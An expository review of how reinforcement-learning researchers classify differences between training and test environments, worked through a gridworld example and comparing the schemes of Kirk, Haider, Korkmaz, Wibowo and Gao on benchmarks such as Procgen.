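# Classifying how test environments differ from training environments in reinforcement learning

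## Training environments, test environments and contexts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. For much of the field's history, researchers tested an agent in the same environment where it had trained, as in two long-standing benchmarks, the Atari video games and the MuJoCo robot simulations. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the resulting agents perform badly when the environment changes even slightly. The usual remedy is to train on some environments and test on others. But the training and test environments can differ in many ways, and a test score is hard to interpret without knowing how they differ.

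### A gridworld as a decision process

Researchers describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which has five components. For example, a robot might start somewhere in the left column of a five-by-five grid and have twenty moves to reach a flag in the right column.

| Ingredient | Symbol | In the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | The squares where the robot can stand |
| Actions | A | Up, down, left, right |
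| Dynamics | T | The probability of each next square, given the present square and the action. On a dry floor the robot moves one square; on ice it slides a second square one time in five |
| Reward function | R | 1 for reaching the flag, 0 for any other move |
| Initial-state distribution | p(s₀) | The probability of starting in each square |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one attempt, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Here the episode ends at the flag, so the return is 1 or 0 and the expected return is the robot's success rate.

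Often the agent receives an observation instead of the full state. An observation function φ maps the state to this observation, and the process is then partially observable. Suppose our robot receives a picture from a camera above the grid. The picture shows the robot, the flag and the colour of the floor, but ice looks the same as dry floor. Painting the floor blue would change every picture but not the movement or the reward.

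### Contexts

So far there is only one gridworld. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced a way to model many environments at once. Its example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location or device. Each visitor has a fixed, hidden parameter, called the context, that determines the dynamics and rewards.

Kirk and colleagues use a later form of the idea, from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021), which makes the context part of the state. The full state is a pair (s, c), where s is the robot's square and c is the context. The only formal condition is that c stays constant within an episode, so any move from (s, c) to a state with a different context has probability zero. The context may affect the initial state, the observations, the dynamics and the reward, but the available actions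 are the same in every context.

In the gridworld, the context is a list of four values: the starting row, the flag's row, whether the floor is dry or icy, and whether it is white, blue or red. Each of these properties is a factor of variation. There are 5 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 150 possible lists, which together form the context set, C. Each list specifies one ordinary gridworld. In other benchmarks, the context is a level number or a random seed instead of a readable list, but it still specifies a particular environment.

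A context does not include chance events inside an episode. For example, it can specify that the ground is icy, but not that the agent slips on move seven. A simulator's random seed could in principle fix every slip in advance, but Kirk and colleagues exclude such seeds from the context because nobody controls that kind of chance outside a simulator.

In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) criticises the requirement that a context stay fixed, and argues that some contexts, such as a robot's battery charge, arise from the agent's own behaviour and drift during an episode. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, battery charge has to be part of the state s.

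### Zero-shot testing

A test now needs two subsets of C: the training contexts, C_train, and the test contexts, C_test. The agent interacts with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps or episodes and produces a policy. Kirk and colleagues then define the objective as the policy's expected return over the test contexts:

J(π) = R(π, M|C_test)

Here M is the whole family of environments, and M|C_test is that family restricted to the test contexts, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. If all 150 gridworlds are equally likely and 50 of them are for testing, each of those 50 has probability 1/50 after rescaling.

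The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no training in the test contexts and no data from them beforehand. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning, by contrast, typically let the agent practise for several episodes in the test context before it is scored. The zero-shot rule permits adaptation within a single episode. A robot with memory can notice that it has slid too far, infer that the floor is icy and steer more cautiously for its remaining moves, but it is not allowed to carry what it learned into a second attempt at the same grid.

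If an agent cannot see the context, a test may be unsolvable, so a poor score does not necessarily reflect a poor agent. Biedenkapp gives a toy example with two actions and two contexts, in which the rewarded action in one context is the unrewarded action in the other. An agent that cannot see the context cannot know which action is right, however long it trains. Ghosh and colleagues showed that a milder version of this problem arises whenever an agent trains on a limited number of contexts. The agent is left uncertain about the rest, which turns even a fully observable environment into a partially observable one.

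### Procgen, the standard example

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduces Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games built for this kind of test. Each level of a game is generated from a random seed, which determines the layout, the artwork and the placement of enemies and objects. The seed is the context, and each game is a separate family of environments. The agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions.

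A benchmark consists of an environment and an evaluation protocol, which specifies the training contexts, the test contexts and the training budget. In easy mode, Procgen's protocol is to train on 200 levels for 25 million steps and test on the full distribution of levels. Hard mode uses 500 training levels and, in practice, 200 million steps.

The full distribution includes the 200 training levels, but some researchers exclude them from the test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests from level 200 onward. This choice matters a lot when the context set is small, but hardly at all when the supply of levels is nearly endless. Suppose the robot trains on 100 of the 150 gridworlds and succeeds in 90% of those but only 30% of the others. A test on all 150 would give a success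 rate of 70%, because the robot trained on two thirds of them.

An experiment by Cobbe and colleagues shows why separate test levels are useful. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one level led to the next, much as in an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent over the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. In another experiment, the team varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 before they performed as well on new levels as on the training levels.

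### The generalisation gap and its weaknesses

The difference between those two performances is the generalisation gap:

GenGap(π) = R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test)

If the robot succeeds in 90% of training gridworlds and 60% of test gridworlds, the gap is 0.3. The gap does not show whether the agent can do the task at all. A robot that moves at random might reach the flag only 15% of the time in both sets, and its gap would be zero. The gap also misleads when the test contexts happen to be easier than the training contexts, for example because more of the floors are dry, or when the rewards in the two sets are on different scales.

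Kirk and colleagues see a use for the gap between training and test performance. Benchmark tasks rarely resemble the eventual application, so someone choosing between algorithms for a new setting might prefer a smaller gap to a higher test score, because performance after deployment should be closer to performance in training. This is reasonable when both algorithms perform well, but not when the gap is small because the agent learned little, as Cobbe and colleagues report for some Procgen games. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging algorithms first by test performance and treating the gap as an additional measure.

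*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with a random policy on the same levels. The agents trained on eight Procgen games for 8 million steps with PPO, a standard algorithm. In CoinRun, where the player runs to a coin worth 10 points, the generalization gap was 0.02. The agents' return on held-out levels was 5.72, against 3.28 for random play. Cobbe and colleagues put the trivially achievable score in CoinRun at 5, based on a policy they trained without letting it see the screen. On a scale from that blind policy (0) to a perfect score (1), Keshari's agents reached only 0.14 despite the small gap.

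The problem was different in Heist, a maze game with locks and keys. In a longer run of 25 million steps, the return on training levels rose to 6.94, well above random play, but the return on held-out levels was 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so length was not the only change. The large gap between training and held-out returns correctly indicated poor generalization, but only by comparing the held-out return with random play can we see that training had no measurable benefit on new levels.

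The gap also depends on how the tester selects actions, which papers seldom discuss. A trained network outputs a probability for each action, and the tester can either sample from those probabilities or always take the most likely action. In the game Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on held-out levels with sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. In Heist after 8 million steps, always taking the most likely action produced a gap of 0.71 between two scores that were both below random play. Keshari also checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven test on held-out levels, and in nine of those the test call does not explicitly set how actions are selected.

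Keshari's agents were weak, with about a third of the usual training in the main experiment. A random baseline matters most for weak agents, because their gaps are harder to trust than a strong agent's. The Heist result probably isn't specific to Keshari's set-up, since Keshari notes that Cobbe and colleagues' own curve for held-out Heist levels in easy mode ends near 2. A random baseline takes minutes to run, so it is hard to see a good reason to leave it out.

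### Why "generalises" needs a specification

Even a high test score with a proper baseline supports only a narrow claim. For example, four robots could each pass a test on new gridworlds, where the first robot faces new floor colours, the second starts from new squares, the third meets ice after training only on dry floors, and the fourth has to reach a flag in a row where the flag never appeared in training. All four "generalise", but we can't infer from any of these results how that robot would do on another robot's test.

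This is why Kirk and colleagues treat zero-shot generalisation as a class of problems. Each choice of environment family, training contexts and test contexts defines a different problem in the class, and progress on one is not guaranteed to carry over to the next. They suggest that it may be impossible to improve generalisation across the whole class, by analogy with the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published that theorem in 1997, and it states that no optimisation method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. In the gridworld, a robot that has learned to ignore floor colour will do well where colour is only decoration, but the same habit will hurt its performance where blue marks the ice.

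Kirk and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not prove it. Real applications are not a random draw from all conceivable environments, so a method could well improve generalisation across most of the cases people care about. The argument does show that such a method must rely on some assumption about how the test environments differ from the training environments, and that anyone claiming success should state that assumption.

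Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran three standard algorithms in a gridworld and found that their ranking depended on which part of the environment changed. The environment changed while the agents were still learning, so the experiment did not test zero-shot generalization. They also cite RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes only, where no method was best across all tasks and types of change.

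### How the classifications developed

The first attempts to sort these differences date from 2018. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) argued that nobody could compare results across studies because each study used its own environments, variations and protocols. For example, one study moved the paddle and obstacles in the Atari game Breakout, while another altered a robot's body. They proposed a common test on six control tasks, varied only the dynamics, and separated interpolation (test parameters similar to those in training) from extrapolation (parameters outside the training range).

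Two months later, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used "interpolation" and "extrapolation" differently. They sorted the states of a single game into three groups: those the trained agent visits (repetition), those it doesn't visit but could under another policy (interpolation), and those it could never reach (extrapolation).

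Kirk and colleagues addressed the two questions together in a survey first released in 2021 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2023. They recorded what changes in each of 55 environments (initial state, observations, dynamics or reward). They separately described how test contexts can relate to training contexts, including new combinations of familiar values alongside interpolation and extrapolation. In *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) found that the field still needed an agreed standard for what generalisation means, and proposed sorting approaches by which part of the decision process is expected to vary.

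Wibowo and colleagues published the latest scheme in June 2026. It lists five places where a change can originate. Four match those of Kirk and colleagues, and the fifth is how the policy is run, for example at lower numerical precision on cheaper hardware. Wibowo and colleagues also record when the change happens: between training and deployment, during ongoing interaction, or both. They ask researchers to limit claims of robustness to the changes and timings tested.

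## Deciding which part of the environment changes

Kirk and colleagues classify environments by which of four components differ between contexts: the initial state, the observations, the dynamics or the reward. They don't lay out a step-by-step method, but one follows from their definitions:

1. Decide what belongs to the state s and what belongs to the context c.
2. Pick one factor of variation, and take two contexts that differ in that factor only.
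3. Write down the initial-state distribution, observation function, dynamics and reward function for both contexts.
4. Label the factor with every component that differs.

In the gridworld, s is the robot's square, and each of the four values in the context illustrates one component.

| Component | Dependence on context | Factor | Difference between two contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s₀ ∣ c) | Starting row | Episodes start in row 2 or in row 4 |
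| Observation | φ(s, c) | Floor colour | The same square produces a white picture or a blue one |
| Dynamics | T(s′ ∣ s, a, c) | Dry or icy floor | A move right from column 1 always ends in column 2 on a dry floor, but ends in column 3 one time in five on ice |
| Reward | R(s, a, s′, c) | Flag's row | Arriving at the right-hand square of row 2 earns 1 or 0 |

A tint on the camera lens would count as an observation change, like blue paint. Kirk and colleagues call a change in the starting conditions "state variation" because those conditions also affect which states can occur later.

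An environment's labels describe everything that varies in it, but a particular test may change only some of it. Suppose a robot trains on dry and icy floors in white and blue, and is then tested on dry and icy floors in red. The environment's dynamics vary, but the robot has already practised on both surfaces, so only the colour is new. To classify a test, we therefore have to compare its training contexts with its test contexts, rather than just copy the environment's labels.

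Kirk and colleagues apply the same split to a self-driving car. A new location changes the initial-state distribution, weather and time of day change the observations, a different road surface changes the dynamics, and a new destination changes the reward. The car may be able to infer some of these changes from its sensors, but someone has to tell it the destination.

### Why reward changes need another design choice

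One policy can serve every goal only if the agent knows the current goal or can discover it. If the gridworld camera no longer shows the flag, the robot can still succeed every time on a dry floor with twenty moves. It drives to the top row, crosses to the right column and goes down it, which takes at most twelve moves.

Now suppose the robot starts in the middle row and has only eight moves. It can reach the flag in any row within six, so it would always succeed if it could see the flag. If it can't see the flag, it needs ten moves to visit all five possible squares. With eight it can visit at most four, so it succeeds at most 80% of the time if all five rows are equally likely.

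Most benchmarks with changing rewards give the policy a description of the goal, such as a target state or a written instruction. Kirk and colleagues point out an exception, MDP Playground, which lets researchers change the reward function but has no way to describe the new one to the agent.

### The Principle of Unchanged Optimality

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, proposed a general rule for benchmarks: a single policy should exist that is optimal in all the training and test environments. In symbols, there should be a policy π* such that

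R(π*, M_c) = max_π R(π, M_c) for every c in C_train and C_test

where M_c is the environment in context c. This is stricter than asking for the best average. In the eight-move gridworld, the route through four squares has the best average, but in the context where the flag is in the fifth square, it scores 0 and another policy would score 1.

Irpan and Song note that supervised learning usually meets this condition automatically. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone changes the brightness. Similarly, new background textures in the game CoinRun don't change the best move.

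Their main example of a violation involves dynamics. In many MuJoCo tasks, the agent observes only the positions and velocities of a simulated robot's joints. If the researcher changes gravity or friction between contexts, a single observation can be identical under low and high gravity because it doesn't include acceleration. A feedforward policy receives only the current observation, so it has to respond the same way in both contexts and can't be optimal in both, since the best actions differ.

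Irpan and Song accept that training for the best average performance can still produce a robust policy, and that this may be good enough in practice. Their objection is mostly theoretical. If each context has a different optimal policy, the best policy for a small training set may not be the one we want for the full set, and the benchmark rewards memorisation. They call ignoring the principle "an empirical bet" that the environments are regular enough, and the training methods limited enough, to avoid this problem.

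The remedy is to give the policy the information it lacks, either by adding the gravity value to the observation or by letting the policy use its history, for example through a recurrent network. Irpan and Song cite work in which a recurrent policy trained under randomised dynamics encoded the hidden physical parameters in its internal state. Whether a test satisfies the principle therefore depends on the agent's inputs and memory as well as on the environment. Memory may not restore the principle completely, because the agent must act before it has any history, and an early mistake can have serious consequences.

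Kirk and colleagues say the principle is often difficult or impossible to check for changes in reward, and easier to check for changes in observations and initial states. But observation changes can violate it too. If a red tint on the camera hides a red flag, the robot again has to search.

### Hard cases

The gridworld image normally shows the flag, so moving the flag changes the observation function as well as the reward. Strictly, the flag's position gets both labels. The same is true of any goal the agent can see or read, because the agent gets that information through its observations. Kirk and colleagues don't add an observation label for this reason alone. They list BabyAI, a gridworld with written instructions, under reward and initial state only.

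Which part of the environment changes also depends on what we include in the state. We could have included the flag's square in s. The reward rule would then be the same in every context (1 when the robot's square matches the flag's), and moving the flag would change the initial state instead of the reward. The robot's experience would be the same under either description. Kirk and colleagues use some labels that fit this second description. They list MiniGrid, a family of gridworlds in which the agent often has to reach a goal square, under initial state alone. They list Procgen under initial state and observations, although its seeds also determine the positions of objects that the player has to collect.

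Neither description is wrong, but two benchmarks that both move the goal can get different labels. A classification should therefore specify what the state includes. The formal definition treats the pair (s, c) as the full state, so every change is a change in the initial state of the full process. The four-way split makes sense only after we separate s from c.

A single change can alter several components of the environment. Rain darkens a car's camera image and makes the road slippery, so it changes both observations and dynamics. Moving a robot from a simulator to the real world usually changes the initial states, observations and dynamics, but probably not the reward. Researchers can label such a test with every component that changed, but if the agent fails, they can't tell from that test which change was responsible. In a simulator, they can separate the two effects of rain by testing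 the car on a road that looks wet but has normal grip, and on a slippery road that looks dry.

Two Procgen seeds rarely differ in just one factor, so the second step of the procedure fails. Kirk and colleagues write that to measure generalisation along a particular factor, researchers would have to label the generated levels or expose the generator's parameters, and that setting those parameters to chosen values often takes still more work. We can use the labels for Procgen to see what the generator can vary, but not to explain why an agent failed on a particular level.

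Environments that differ only in their seed can satisfy the Principle of Unchanged Optimality. Irpan and Song describe MuJoCo experiments in which the seed sets only the starting state and everything afterwards is deterministic. A policy that is optimal from every starting state is then optimal for every seed. This would not generally hold if the seed also fixed chance events during the episode, because an agent that knew it would slip on move seven could plan for it.

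### New actions

Kirk and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that the available actions are the same in every context. They call this assumption "almost untouched" in reinforcement learning, and leave new actions out of their survey because there was very little work on them. Irpan and Song's notation allows each environment its own action set, but they do not explore this possibility.

Some changes to actions fit the existing scheme. Swapping the robot's "up" and "down" buttons is a change in dynamics, because the robot still has the same four buttons and only their effects differ. We could even treat a new button as a change in dynamics, by including it from the start and making it do nothing in the training contexts. But that label would hide the main difficulty, which is that the robot has never had a reason to press the new button.

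*Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) studies unseen actions as a separate problem. In its main environment, CREATE, the agent steers a ball towards a goal by placing tools such as cannons, fans and trampolines. About half of the 2,111 tools are for training and a quarter are for testing. An ordinary policy network has one output per action, so it has no output for a new tool. The paper's policy, π(a | s, A), takes the set of available tools, A, as an input. It gives each tool a score based on the current state and a numerical summary of how the tool behaves, then converts the scores into probabilities.

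Each summary comes from recordings of a test ball hitting the tool, which the researchers make separately from the task. The agent therefore never practises with the test tools, but it receives data about them. Jain and colleagues call this zero-shot, though it is a borderline case under Kirk and colleagues' rule against data from the test environments. Some such information is unavoidable, since an agent cannot choose sensibly among unfamiliar tools it knows nothing about.

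The policy outperformed the alternatives that Jain and colleagues tried. Its generalisation gap grew when entire classes of tool, such as fans and conveyor belts, appeared only in the test, although it still performed reasonably well. On one task, a policy trained from scratch on the new tools needed around 3 million steps to match the zero-shot result.

Five years later, Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, still described unseen actions as "relatively underexplored". They reduced the number of recordings per tool from 45 to between five and nine. With five recordings, their method got the ball to the goal in 23% of episodes on a task called Push, compared with 3% for Jain and colleagues' method, but it never did so on a harder task called Obstacle.

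Even reordering familiar actions can make a trained policy fail. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer in a gridworld with 50 actions, each a sequence of three moves. Its success rate fell when they reordered the actions or replaced them with new ones. They then built a version without a fixed output for each action, and it performed well in both cases. But this model infers what the actions do over several episodes, so the test is not zero-shot in Kirk and colleagues' sense. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) reports a similar weakness in policies tested without retraining. In a regularly structured maze, one method kept most of its performance after two actuators were added, but every method failed when the actuators were reordered.

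The problem has become more practical with language-model agents, because the software tools they call often change. *Toolcompass* (2026) defines a test much like Jain and colleagues', in which none of the test tools appear in training. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a changed action space more broadly. In one of its tests, a tool that multiplied a value by 0.5 during training now multiplies it by 0.1, and its written description changes to match. Under Kirk and colleagues' scheme, this would be a change in dynamics and observations, because the agent can still call the same tool.

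*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained two small language models with reinforcement learning in one text environment at a time, then tested them in four others with different actions, observations and background knowledge. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, but by only about 3 points on average in the others. Because the observations and background knowledge changed along with the actions, we can't attribute the difference to the actions alone.

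One result does suggest that actions matter. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's score in WebShop, an online shopping task, fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and that the model came to depend on the list. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation.

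### Other agents

Kirk and colleagues also exclude multi-agent reinforcement learning, where an agent may have to face new opponents or cooperate with new team-mates. They acknowledge that their mathematics could cover these cases by treating the other players as part of the dynamics. For example, suppose a second robot shares the grid and chooses its action b with a policy π_c that depends on the context. From the first robot's point of view, the dynamics are

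T(s′ | s, a, c) = Σ_b π_c(b | s) T₂(s′ | s, a, b)

where T₂ gives the next state when both robots act, and s now includes both robots' positions. Replacing the second robot with a more aggressive one changes π_c, and therefore T.

Kirk and colleagues exclude multi-agent problems for practical reasons, because methods for these problems tend to be quite different and explicitly use the fact that the variation comes from other players. For instance, an agent can try to model an opponent's strategy, which isn't possible when the variation comes from something like ice. They do include work that trains a single agent among others to make its environment more varied, and they count a change in those other agents as a change in dynamics.

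This treatment works best when the other player follows a fixed policy throughout the episode. If the second robot learns as it plays, the state must include what it has learned so far, just as it includes the battery charge in Biedenkapp's example.

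## Other classifications, and where they disagree about the same test

The four components are only one way to label a change between training and testing. An engineer responsible for a warehouse robot may want to know which hazards the training left out, while someone testing a robot arm may want to know whether a change affects the camera image or the written instruction. Researchers have built classifications for these and other purposes, and the classifications sometimes give the same test different labels.

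### Hazards in a warehouse

Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted hazards by the element of the Markov decision process that they affect: the states S, the actions A, the transition function P, the reward function R or the starting-state distribution μ₀. They proposed this scheme because they considered existing terms, such as domain adaptation, distributional shift and robust reinforcement learning, ambiguous when applied to reinforcement learning. They presented it at an AI safety workshop a few months before the survey by Kirk and colleagues came out.

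Haider and colleagues use the example of an automated vehicle that must reach a destination in a warehouse without hitting anything. The hazards, all absent during training, are workers, other robots, a changed layout, multiple goals, an unusual starting position, faults in the vehicle and noisy sensors. They trace each hazard to one or two elements, so that engineers can deal with it separately. They treat detecting the hazard and reacting to it as a different problem.

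Unlike Kirk and colleagues' scheme, this one allows the sets of states and actions to change. It also has no observation function, because it assumes the vehicle sees the state directly. The scheme therefore has to classify a noisy sensor under one of its five elements, even though nothing in the warehouse has changed. In effect, "state" means whatever the vehicle receives, so the scheme can't distinguish a sensor fault, such as a scratched lens, from a change in the warehouse, such as a scratched wall.

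### Tests derived from training methods

Korkmaz starts from methods for improving generalisation and sorts them by what they modify. Some methods modify only the training algorithm, for example by adding a regulariser. Others modify the rewards, the states, the transition probabilities or the policy's action probabilities that the algorithm works with at each step. A method that modifies states, for instance, replaces the state at time t with

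ŝ_t = F_{t−1}(H_{t−1}, s_t)

Here H_{t−1} is the full history up to the previous step. Korkmaz turns the method into a test by applying the same function F while a trained policy runs. For example, training on altered images is a method, and showing altered images to a trained policy is the corresponding test. The method and the test don't have to match. Korkmaz writes G_S^π for an agent trained with modified states and tested with modified action probabilities.

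F can use the history, so these tests include an adversary that watches the agent and chooses each disturbance in response. A context is less convenient for representing such an adversary, because it stays constant within an episode and would have to describe the adversary's whole strategy in advance.

The definitions are less clear about observations. The definition above appears under the heading "Generalization Through Observations", but it modifies the state. Suppose F turns row 2 of the gridworld into row 3. This could mean that the camera shows the robot one row away from its real position, or that something has pushed the robot into row 3. The robot needs to correct for the error only in the first case. Korkmaz's examples, data augmentation and adversarial perturbations, suggest the first reading.

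The reward definition has a narrower problem. Its function receives the current reward and the history up to the previous step, but not the square the robot has just reached. Taken literally, the definition allows a test that doubles every reward, but not one that rewards the robot for reaching a new flag. And since a trained policy doesn't normally receive rewards as an input, a test that modifies only the rewards changes the robot's score but not its behaviour.

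### One step, five factors

Wibowo and colleagues classify a change by where it originates in the interaction between agent and environment. They consider a single step, in which the environment is in state s, the agent receives observation o and takes action a, and the environment moves to state s′ and pays reward r. The probability of all five together is

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o ∣ s) · π(a ∣ o) · p(s′ ∣ s, a) · p(r ∣ s, a, s′)

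To see what each factor does, suppose the gridworld robot starts on ice in the left column, in either row 2 or row 4. We want the probability that it starts in row 2, presses "right" and slides to column 3.

| Factor | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p(s) | How often the environment is in this state | 0.5, because the two starting rows are equally likely |
| p(o ∣ s) | How often the sensors produce this observation in this state | 1, because the camera always shows the correct square |
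| π(a ∣ o) | How often the agent responds with this action | 0.9 for "right" |
| p(s′ ∣ s, a) | How often the action leads to this next state | 0.2, the chance of sliding a second square |
| p(r ∣ s, a, s′) | How often the transition earns this reward | 1, because a move that misses the flag always earns 0 |

The product is 0.09. On a dry floor the fourth factor would be 0, and so would the product.

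Wibowo and colleagues define a distributional shift as any difference in this joint distribution between two periods, such as training and testing. If the joint distribution differs, at least one factor must differ, but a factor can differ without changing the joint distribution. For example, if ice forms on a square that the robot never visits, the dynamics there change, but p(s) is 0 for that square, so the product is still 0. By this definition, the ice causes a shift only for a robot that crosses the square.

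The first factor needs some care, because after the first move it depends on the others:

p(s_{t+1} = s′) = Σ_{s,o,a} p(s_t = s) · p(o ∣ s) · π(a ∣ o) · p(s′ ∣ s, a)

Ice changes where the robot is likely to be on its second move, even if it starts in the same place. If we counted every change in p(s) as a separate source, we would count the ice twice. In a revised version of their paper, Wibowo and colleagues therefore list only the initial-state distribution, p(s₀), as a source, and treat differences in the states visited later as effects.

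Kirk and colleagues' scheme has no counterpart to the policy factor, π(a ∣ o), because a context in their scheme describes only the environment. An earlier version of Wibowo and colleagues' paper included policy changes that come from learning. The revised version refers instead to "policy implementation", such as running the same trained network at lower numerical precision.

The earlier version illustrates this with an example in which the agent switches actions only because of an arithmetic mistake. Two actions have estimated values of −0.12 and −0.39 at full precision. After conversion to 8-bit integers, the values become −0.26 and 0.07, so the agent switches to the second action. The calculation multiplies two numbers that have each been scaled up by 127, then adds a constant scaled up by 127 only once. With the constant on the correct scale, the values are −0.13 and −0.39, and the agent's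 choice stays the same. The category is still sensible, because rounding can change an action when two values are nearly tied.

### The mirrored camera

Two changes can cancel out in what the agent sees, a point Wibowo and colleagues make with a mirrored camera. In the gridworld, suppose the flag is in the middle row and the robot always starts in the top-left corner during training. In the test, the robot starts in the bottom-left corner, but the camera flips the picture from top to bottom. The first picture is then identical to the one in training, with the robot in the top-left corner and the flag in the middle row.

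The distribution of first observations, p(o), is therefore unchanged. The joint distribution p(s, o) is not:

- In training, the pair (top-left corner, picture of top-left corner) has probability 1.
- In the test, that pair has probability 0, and (bottom-left corner, picture of top-left corner) has probability 1.

Both the initial-state distribution and the observation function have changed. The robot has learned to press "down" to get from the top row to the flag, but it is actually in the bottom row, so it presses against the wall and stays there. Software that checked only the first picture for a shift would find nothing wrong. Wibowo and colleagues leave for future work the question of when anyone can identify the source of a shift from data alone.

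### When the change happens

Wibowo and colleagues classify changes into three regimes by when they happen. In out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, the change happens between training and evaluation. In non-stationary adaptation, it happens while the agent is still learning. The third regime combines the two. The same new friction value can appear in any of the three, but a good result in one is little evidence of a good result in the others, because an agent that fails at first may recover if it is allowed to keep learning.

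A zero-shot test belongs in the OOD regime, but that regime also includes tests that Kirk and colleagues would exclude. One example is the test of RL², a 2016 method, in which agents trained on small mazes faced larger ones. The agent's recurrent memory carries information between episodes in the same maze, whereas the zero-shot rule would require the agent to succeed in its first episode. Wibowo and colleagues still classify the test as OOD because the network's trained parameters stay fixed.

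### Sorting by what a robot sees, reads and does

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, take the robot's inputs and outputs as their starting point. Their scheme, ★-Gen (pronounced "star-gen"), is for robots that receive camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The tester picks a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and changes one thing about it. The change is

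- visual if the distribution of first camera images differs,
- semantic if the instruction differs,
- behavioural if an expert would have to act differently.

A change can have more than one of these labels, so there are seven possible categories (2³ − 1). Gao and colleagues define 22 narrower "axes" within these categories.

| Category | Number of axes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 4 | The sink is red |
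| Semantic | 5 | The instruction refers to the carrot as "the orange object" |
| Behavioural | 2 | The carrot is heavier but looks the same |
| Visual and behavioural | 5 | The carrot lies somewhere else |
| Semantic and behavioural | 4 | The carrot has to go in the sink instead of on the plate |
| Visual and semantic | 1 | A purple cup becomes blue, and the instruction now mentions a blue cup |
| All three | 1 | A zucchini replaces the carrot, in the scene and in the instruction |

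A purely behavioural change is by definition invisible in a single image. The robot therefore gets the same input but needs a different response, which is the problem Irpan and Song found with hidden gravity.

These categories do not match the four components one-to-one. In the gridworld, a new starting row and a new flag position are each both visual and behavioural, but Kirk and colleagues' definitions put the first under initial state and the second under reward. The category can also depend on the wording of the base task. Changing a cup from purple to blue is purely visual if the instruction is "pick up the cup", but both visual and semantic if it is "pick up the purple cup", because the instruction then has to change too.

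Gao and colleagues tried the scheme on real robots. In the larger of two case studies, they ran 885 trials of three models on four base tasks and 55 variations, covering 13 of the 22 axes. The models had learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the classification doesn't depend on how a policy was trained. All three were mostly weak on semantic changes, despite being built on language models. The second study, with a two-armed robot, covered seven axes in 390 trials.

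The first study also gives some evidence about whether the categories are useful. If a category groups similar challenges, models that do well on one of its axes should do well on the others. The average correlation was 0.84 among visual axes and 0.87 among axes that were both semantic and behavioural, but only 0.36 among those that were both visual and behavioural and −0.07 among semantic axes. Between axes from different categories, it was 0.02. Gao and colleagues suggest that the semantic axes require very different kinds of reasoning, since understanding a rephrased instruction has little in common with knowing the colour of a basketball. All of these correlations are rough because they come from only a handful of models. They support some of the categories, but a single score for "semantic generalisation" probably hides important differences between the semantic axes.

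Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their axes are not the only way to group these changes, and call categorising generalisation "an inherently subjective process". They do consider the seven categories exhaustive for robots with these inputs and outputs. That is true as a matter of counting, but the behavioural label still involves some judgement, because it depends on which expert the tester has in mind. If someone blocks one handle of a two-handled mug, an expert who always used that handle must change behaviour, while an expert who used the other need not.

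### The same six tests under each scheme

The table below applies the definitions to six common tests. Not all of the researchers discussed every test, so some entries are inferences from their definitions.

| Test | Kirk and colleagues | Haider and colleagues | Korkmaz | Wibowo and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background colour | Observation | States | States | Initial state | Visual |
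| Lights that move during the episode | Observation | States and transitions | States | Dynamics | Visual, if the first image differs |
| New camera angle | Observation | States | States | Observation | Visual |
| Action noise | Dynamics | Transitions | Policy or transitions | Dynamics | Behavioural, if an expert would act differently |
| New target location | Reward | Reward | Reward | Initial state | Visual and behavioural, or semantic and behavioural if only the instruction changes |
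| New robot arm | Dynamics, and observation if the arm is in view | Transitions, and actions if the controls differ | Transitions | Dynamics, and initial state if the arm looks different | Visual and behavioural |

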